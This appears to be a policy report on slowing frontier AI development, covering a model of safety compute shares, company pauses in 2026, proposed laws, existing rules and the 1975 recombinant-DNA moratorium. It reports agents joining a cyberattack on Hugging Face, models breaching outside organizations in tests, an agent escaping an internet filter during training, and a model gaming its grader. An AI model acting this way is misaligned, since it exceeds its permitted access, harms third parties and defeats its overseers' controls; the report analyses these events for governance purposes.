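Suppose customers may lose 11.5 percent of the value they would have received during the 18 months of development, or about two months' worth. If the company divides its computing power the same way throughout, it can raise the share for safety research from 5 to 14.8 percent, which lowers the risk from 75 to 58 percent. If it concentrates the safety work at the beginning, the risk falls to 51 percent for the same loss to customers. This plan starts with more than a third of computing power in safety research and returns to 5 percent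 by the halfway point in capability. Early research makes all later development safer, and customers lose less at that stage because the models are weaker and computing power is scarcer. If the full-speed risk is 25 percent instead of 75, the same approach lowers it to 14 percent.

Two months of early services are worth less than 0.4 percent of the five-year value. Under learn-then-replay, customers lose about 35 times as much and everything is delayed by a year, but the risk falls to 2 percent at the same productivity. Moving customers' computing power into safety research is therefore a first step in which customers lose little, but it leaves a danger that hardly anyone would accept if the scenario is right.

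Taking computing power from capability research gives safety researchers more time before each new capability arrives. But customers then wait longer for better models, and for the day when capability research ends and the company can use its computing power to serve them. Gan finds that the extra computing power for safety should come from customers alone if they could use more than 63.5 percent of the total once development ends. If they could use less, some should also come from capability research.

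This answer depends on how a company already divides its computing power. The more it devotes to capability research, the less time it loses by taking one percentage point away from that research. Once capability research takes more than 64 percent, it should contribute computing power to safety no matter how much customers could use. Anthropic's accounts show that at least 73 percent of its spending on computing power in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, but that includes free users and the company's internal work. One estimate puts research at only about half of OpenAI's spending in 2025. The same rule about where safety computing power should come from may therefore suit one company but not another.

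Setting the shares before knowing how well safety research works does little harm unless that research also advances capability. In Gan's tests without this overlap, the best constant shares chosen in advance came within 0.3 percentage points of the best choice with full knowledge. With overlap, the gap grew to as much as 5.9 points in his main case. Development then went faster and cost customers less than the regulator had expected, so a better-informed regulator would have demanded more safety research. Early trials with published safety research, which the AI Futures Project recommends starting now, could show how often this happens before a government fixes the larger shares.

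## What companies and governments have done

Up to early December 2026, caution mostly meant that companies stopped parts of their own work for a few weeks, on conditions they set and judged themselves. Lawmakers had made developers disclose more about their models but had given regulators little power to stop a dangerous one. On 30 November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proposed stronger rules for the whole industry.

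### Promises to pause

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic promised to stop developing more capable models if it could not make them safe enough. It removed that promise in February 2026. Under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). Anthropic now relies on published safety plans and regular risk reports.

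This change has some justification, since a company that pauses alone in a close race may only let a less careful rival take the lead. But Amodei says American companies are usually only a few months apart, so the exception could apply most of the time. The exception also makes the promise a weaker signal to rivals, who have little reason to follow a commitment that lapses when they get close.

OpenAI's equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, defines levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards that each level requires. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach the highest level, Critical, for cyberattacks. It began releasing the model two days later and limited the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. The threshold affected who could use the model's most dangerous abilities but did not prevent its release. That could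 be reasonable if the safeguards work, but OpenAI both set the threshold and decided whether it had met the requirements.

### The pauses of 2026

Accidents led to the first pauses. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its *agents* (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) when they broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. METR investigated and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. At the end of the month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three outside organizations during badly configured tests. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic had deliberately run those models without their normal cyber safeguards.

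OpenAI paused some training for two weeks in August, then announced a much wider pause in September. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traces the second pause to an agent that got past an internet filter during training and questioned an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked that pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. Anthropic's later measures did not follow any particular incident.

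| Measure | Trigger | What stopped | What continued | Condition for resuming | Who checked | Known result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August: two weeks | The Hugging Face attack | Training to prepare the latest models for release; the largest planned run waited until 28 August | Existing products | Stronger controls | OpenAI; METR and Redwood Research examined the attack | New alarms; another incident on 20 September |
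| OpenAI, September | An agent escaped an internet filter | Training, testing and tool use for the most capable models | Safety work; less capable models | OpenAI's confidence in additional safeguards | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra shelved; GPT-6.2 Astra out by late November |
| Anthropic, summer: several weeks | Claude's unauthorized actions in tests | Outside cyber tests; riskier training environments; some new product features | Other training; releases | Security criteria for returning reassigned teams to their old work | Anthropic | Automatic blocking of escape attempts; tighter internet access |
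| Anthropic, November: at least six weeks | None; a precaution | The first stage of training for the next model | Existing products; other research | Anthropic's satisfaction with progress by January | Anthropic | None yet |
| Anthropic, from November: 14 days per model | Each new model that advances the frontier | Its use in research to make later models more capable | Safety research; research with older models | The end of the 14 days | No outside checker named | Too early to tell |

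Companies used some of this time well. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI installed tools to alert its safety and security staff within 30 minutes of worrying activity, and to pause the model automatically if nobody resolves the alert within that time. Anthropic built a system that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test, ends the task and calls a human. It also cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security and related work, and Axios reported that each reassigned team had to meet set criteria before going back. These were the most definite conditions in any of the pauses, although they applied to the return of staff and not to a model.

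OpenAI's agent escaped the filter only about three weeks after the company restarted its largest training run. OpenAI had evidently left at least one weakness unfixed during the August pause. But it noticed the escape and stopped the affected run, which is better than discovering the problem after a release.

The effect of the September pause is harder to judge. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* describes the pause as safety and security work that carried "a real competitive cost". By late November the company had released GPT-6.2 Astra. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* describes the model as highly intelligent but "pretty misaligned", and finds that it tends to pursue whatever an AI grader would reward, even when the user wants something else. One reviewer's impression is weak evidence about the pause, but OpenAI has published no measure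 of how much the pause reduced the danger.

Anthropic delayed the start of its next model's *pretraining*, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, from November to January. It wanted to align the model better and make its *weights*, the learned settings that determine how it behaves, harder to steal. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that dozens of technical staff had already moved to alignment, security and related work, and that more than 100 others were following, including senior leaders. The company also found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems, according to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026).

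Six weeks is short compared with the waits calculated earlier. If safety research lowers the risk by 20 percent a year, six more weeks of it would reduce a 50 percent risk to 48.7 percent. Moving so many people could speed up the research, and better security is valuable whatever happens to alignment. Rivals carried on in the meantime, and Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four new Gemini 4 models from Google between mid-October and 18 November.

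Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse, though only after several releases that autumn. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Amodei called the setbacks to internal and commercial launches "costly delays".

### Amodei's proposed law

In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed three steps. Companies would give outside evaluators employee-like access, democratic governments and the industry would manage the pace of AI together, and the United States would seek safety cooperation with China while keeping its chip export controls. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for competitors, and OpenAI promised to match it. The second essay, published on 30 November, outlined a law that would apply only to frontier companies.

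Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* sets out Amodei's five principles. Companies would have to assess a new frontier model's alignment, monitoring and security when they started training it or using it internally, and again before releasing it. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. If the risk was unacceptable, regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use. Evaluators would work inside every frontier company, much as supervisors do in banks. Companies would have to wait before using a much more capable model to develop its successors. Regulators would stop companies from training or deploying models beyond certain capability thresholds unless safety improved to match.

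The rules on training and internal use are the most important change, because testing only before release would miss both sabotage by a misaligned model and a coup by insiders.

Mowshowitz supports risk assessments but suspects that a careless company could evade them without much difficulty. He points out that Anthropic wrote a safety framework to comply with California's law, separate from its own policy. He also thinks companies have given embedded evaluators less access than promised because they want to protect their intellectual property. The limits Anthropic placed on METR's review support this.

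Amodei prefers capability thresholds to limits on computing power. He suggests that a qualified agency, such as the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, should set them, but he proposes no numbers. Unlike a cap on computing power, a capability threshold would not become less restrictive as algorithms improve. But regulators would still have to decide how much safety progress should accompany a given increase in capability, without a way to measure that progress.

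Anthropic's CEO also proposes that federal law be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Under his proposal, complying with the law would not protect a company from lawsuits over harm caused by its negligence.

Anthropic's earlier lobbying was apparently less ambitious. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* describes a draft bill the company was promoting in October. Under the draft, only the Commerce Department could have asked a federal judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of more than 50 people being killed or seriously injured. The draft would also have overridden some state rules, although an Anthropic official soon said the company would revise that part. If this account is right, Amodei's essay proposes a much earlier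 intervention, but no bill yet contains that proposal.

### How much a waiting period would slow development

Under Amodei's plan, a company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to develop the next frontier models. Safety work would be exempt, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Amodei compares the waiting period to a control rod, which keeps the reaction in a nuclear reactor from running away. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, which Amodei says could grow longer.

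A 60-day wait delays progress by much less than 60 days per model, because researchers continue to use the previous one. Suppose a new model makes research *s* times as fast as the old one did. During a wait of *W* days, researchers finish work that would have taken only *W*/*s* days with the new model, so they lose

W − W/s

days. If each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast, a 60-day wait costs 20 days per generation, or 120 days over six generations. A 14-day wait costs about 28 days over the same six.

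Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, get similar results from the AI Futures Project's far more detailed model of progress toward superintelligence. In that model, a 60-day wait delays superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delays it by 37. These figures depend on the model's assumptions about how strongly AI speeds up research, but the mechanism would operate in any model where older systems remain useful. Even a 126-day delay is much shorter than the extra year or two that Amodei had hoped for, and in the worked example it would reduce a 50 percent risk only to about 46 percent.

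The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compared Amodei's first essay to advising someone driving at 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon to slow down to 50. After seeing the 14-day figure, he changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) and repeated that the driver needs to stop.

Besides delaying superintelligence, a waiting period gives people a chance to find out whether a model is trustworthy before it can influence its successor. Its value for this depends more on what testers do during the wait, and whether they can extend it, than on how much it postpones superintelligence. The two weeks in Anthropic's experiment are very little time for this, and the model does not have to pass any test at the end. The nine-month lag in the AI Futures Project's proposal would give testers about 20 times as long.

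The exemption for safety work creates another difficulty, because a company could call nearly any use of its new model safety research. A complete ban on internal use would be easier for inspectors to check, but it would deprive safety researchers of their best tool.

### OpenAI's limit on superintelligence

On the same day as Amodei's second essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, proposed limits on how much smarter than people superintelligence may become. They argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it was far beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improved. A company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI wants the requirements for the first threshold to focus on *monitorability*, or how well people can observe and understand what a model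 is doing, because more capable models have become harder to monitor.

This proposal addresses how far development should eventually go, a question that Amodei's leaves out. It would cover a future in which every safety test succeeds but humans can no longer follow the decisions that shape their lives. It includes no number, date or enforcement body. Altman calls it a high-level idea whose details "will matter a lot", according to NDTV Profit.

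OpenAI's suggested measure is *perplexity*, used alongside other tests. Perplexity describes how well a model predicts text. Language models divide text into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and estimate the probability of each possible next token. If a model gave the actual tokens in a passage the probabilities *p1* to *pN*, its average loss is

L = −(1/N) · Σ ln(p_i),

and its perplexity is e^L. Lower is better. A model that gave every correct token a 40 percent chance would have a loss of 0.92 and a perplexity of 2.5, as if it were choosing at random among two and a half equally likely tokens.

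In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argues that AI advances mainly through training better predictors of huge amounts of text, so the predictors' accuracy shows how fast the field is moving. He published OpenAI's own scores, although they help competitors see where the company stands. According to Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and the latest models below 0.8. These scores are logarithms, like *L*. If they are natural logarithms for each token, the typical probability of the correct token rose from about 37 percent to 40 percent, and then to more than 45 percent.

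The first problem with a perplexity limit is that training after pretraining can make a model much more capable without changing its score. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little in perplexity. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from this later training and from models that reason at length before answering. A limit set in 2023 just below GPT-4's score would therefore have allowed most of that progress.

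Comparisons between companies are also unreliable. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 900. If one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 800 longer ones, their average losses per token are 0.90 and 1.13. Measuring the loss per character would correct this, but the score would still depend on which text the companies used. A model that had already seen the passage in training would score better without being more capable. OpenAI acknowledges that it has little text it can be sure its models have not seen, and Toby Ord suspects that part of the pattern in its scores is an artifact of the measurement.

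Perplexity also gives no natural point for saying that AI is too far ahead of people, because models had passed humans on this proposed measure before ChatGPT existed. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Shlegeris et al., 2022) found that people were worse at predicting the next token than even fairly small models of the time.

A model's score on a test text could still be useful as one of several warning signs. A METR employee, speaking for himself, considered it a better basis for pacing AI development than computing power alone, because more efficient methods now drive much of the progress. Companies would have to use the same test text, let outsiders run the test, and combine the score with measures of what finished models can do.

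### What existing rules can stop

No rule in the table gives a regulator a general power to stop a company from training a dangerous model. The dates are when the main duties for frontier developers begin.

| Rule | What companies must do | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (August 2025; enforcement from August 2026) | Assess and reduce the risks of the most powerful general-purpose models; report serious incidents | The European Commission can restrict or recall a model in the EU and impose large fines |
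| California's SB 53 (January 2026) | Publish and follow a safety framework; report serious incidents | No direct power to block a model; fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (January 2027) | Publish safety plans; report serious incidents within 72 hours | No direct power to block a model; fines |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence (September 2026) | Adopt internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Nothing; it is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court |

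The EU has the strongest powers, but they mostly apply to models on the European market. The AI Act exempts research and development done before a model goes on sale, so a company could train a dangerous system elsewhere and use it internally. The EU also postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as hiring, until December 2027 and August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

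California's law makes a voluntary safety policy partly enforceable, because the state can fine a company for breaking its own published framework. But the company writes that framework and can revise it. Such a law would not have kept Anthropic from dropping its pledge to pause, as long as it disclosed the change. Disclosure can still help, because employees, journalists and other governments can see which promises a company has dropped.

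Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord with President Trump. Amodei says it encourages steps similar to embedded evaluators, but he wants the law to go further and cover models that companies use only internally. The accord may prepare companies for such rules by making them appoint auditors and decide who is responsible for safety, but it doesn't give any of those people the power to stop a training run against the company's wishes.

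The Institute for Security and Technology examined a framework that one frontier developer had proposed to policymakers. It found that the provisions for overriding state law were much more complete than those for measuring risk, defining thresholds or creating institutions to assess models. Legislators who adopted such a framework as written could remove state protections before anyone had built the system meant to replace them.

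### Objections to the proposals

Some critics think the danger is too close for gradual measures. According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano warns that AI might take over within six to 12 months and calls for a pause until alignment and security are much better. More than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading, demanding a ban on recursive self-improvement. Amodei's objection that authoritarian states would build powerful AI first does not apply to a pause that includes every serious competitor, and Mowshowitz wants him to say whether he would support such a pause.

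Some people who favor rapid progress accept pacing. Rao (2026) argues in *The Accelerationist Case for Frontier Pacing* that developing AI slowly makes progress smoother and therefore faster overall. This is plausible if accidents would otherwise lead to lawsuits, public hostility and sudden bans, but it gives no reason to accept a delay after the accidents stop.

Another objection is that the rules protect companies already at the frontier. Amodei would exempt smaller developers, and the laws in California and New York apply their main requirements only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million. But according to Lawfare, startups dispute whether such exemptions spare them. A company trying to catch up also faces an obstacle that the leaders did not. If testing cost $20 million a year, it would take 4 percent of the revenue of a company at the $500 million threshold and a negligible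 share of Anthropic's. Governments could reduce the leaders' advantage by paying for the tests or charging according to revenue. Exempting a newcomer from testing would be a mistake if its model was as dangerous as the leaders' models.

Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of the video startup Argil, objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never discusses aligning the officials who could switch it off. Freedom Bunker quotes him calling the plan "Skynet with a press office". The worry is legitimate, because the power to block models is as open to abuse as a risk cap, and a government could also keep a powerful system for its own use. Licensed private testers would bring different problems, since they might depend on the companies for work. Published standards, a right to appeal to a court and more than one approved tester would make abuse harder. Regulators could also order an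 emergency halt before proving their whole case, with a judge reviewing the order within days.

The most personal criticism is that talk of danger helps AI companies make money. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its stock-market debut on 19 November, 11 days before Amodei's second essay. Its shares rose 15.9 percent on the day the essay came out, WPXI reported. Tech Trenches notes that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the essay may explain only part of the rise. It also points out that outsiders cannot verify either the original or the new date for training the next model, and that Anthropic kept releasing products on schedule.

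According to the blog, Anthropic had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October prospectus, which listed it as a risk to investors. The disclosure makes the delay more believable, because companies can face legal penalties for false statements in a prospectus, but it also shows that the delay was not a new response to events in November. The financial motive does not prove that the safety measures are useless, since a measure can both profit a company and reduce danger, but it is a reason for someone other than the company to check them.

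### The moratorium on genetic experiments

In 1974, biologists were learning to combine DNA from different organisms, and some worried that altered bacteria could escape from laboratories and cause disease. In July, Paul Berg and ten colleagues published *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, which asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment, but not other work in the field. One kind would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would insert DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer.

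Scientists appear to have obeyed the moratorium, though no law required it. In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California to decide what should replace it. They agreed to match precautions to the estimated danger of each experiment. Low-risk work needed ordinary laboratory practice, while riskier work needed sealed facilities or weakened bacteria that could not survive outside the laboratory. They continued to postpone the most dangerous experiments. In 1976, the US National Institutes of Health turned these ideas into rules for the researchers it funded. It later relaxed the rules as experiments showed the danger was smaller than feared.

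The moratorium had advantages that a pause by AI companies would lack. It covered specific experiments, so scientists could tell whether they were complying. Most of them worked at universities, where a seven-month delay might postpone a publication but would not threaten a company's survival. They also depended on public funding, which gave the government a way to enforce the later rules. Frontier AI companies compete for enormous revenues, can do much of their work in secret and do not need government grants.

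Scientists in 1975 could also contain their experiments in ways that may not work for AI, because an AI system, unlike a weakened bacterium, might study its container and look for a way out. The episode does show that a competitive field can stop a narrow activity, use the time to design safeguards and then start again. It is not evidence that a moratorium can prevent a catastrophe, because the feared accidents never happened.

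Critics complained that scientists had largely kept the decision to themselves. In 1976, the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted some of the experiments for several months while a board of residents, mostly non-scientists, examined the risks. The board recommended allowing the research with additional precautions. The residents were able to review a technical safety decision without blocking the technology, although they had to judge laboratory rules rather than a machine's goals.

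### What a credible policy needs

A credible cautious policy needs a trigger that people choose before they face pressure to release a model. The trigger could be an event, such as an agent escaping from a test, or a result, such as a model completing a fixed share of AI research tasks without help. OpenAI's pauses began after its agents had escaped. Anthropic's 14-day wait has a better trigger because it applies to every new frontier model, but the company still decides which models qualify.

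Someone outside the company has to check that work has stopped. For the 14-day rule, an evaluator would need records of every research project that used the new model, and the authority to decide whether each one was safety work. For a delay in training, the evaluator would need to know the original schedule and see what the company used the computing power for instead. It should be possible to publish the conclusion without revealing trade secrets. If the company can dismiss the evaluator or suppress an unfavorable finding, the public still has to rely on the company's word.

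A pause reduces the danger mainly through the safety research done during it, so a company that pauses should state which weaknesses it will work on, how many people and chips it will assign to them, and what would count as progress. Fixing 18,000 security problems is useful, but outsiders cannot tell from that number whether the remaining ones would let a thief copy the model.

Any condition for resuming must be one the company could fail. A condition for monitorability, for example, might require the company's monitors to find a set share of the hidden faults that outsiders planted in test models. Anthropic's own satisfaction with its progress is not enough, because the executives who judge that progress would gain from resuming.

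Finally, the policy needs a deadline for reviewing the pause. Without one, a temporary measure could become permanent because nobody wants to take responsibility for ending it. But if work restarts automatically on a fixed date, a company can just wait for that date. A better rule would require an independent body to review the pause after, say, 90 days, then either approve the safeguards or extend the pause for another limited period and publish its reasons. The company could appeal, and the body would have to explain what evidence could change its decision.
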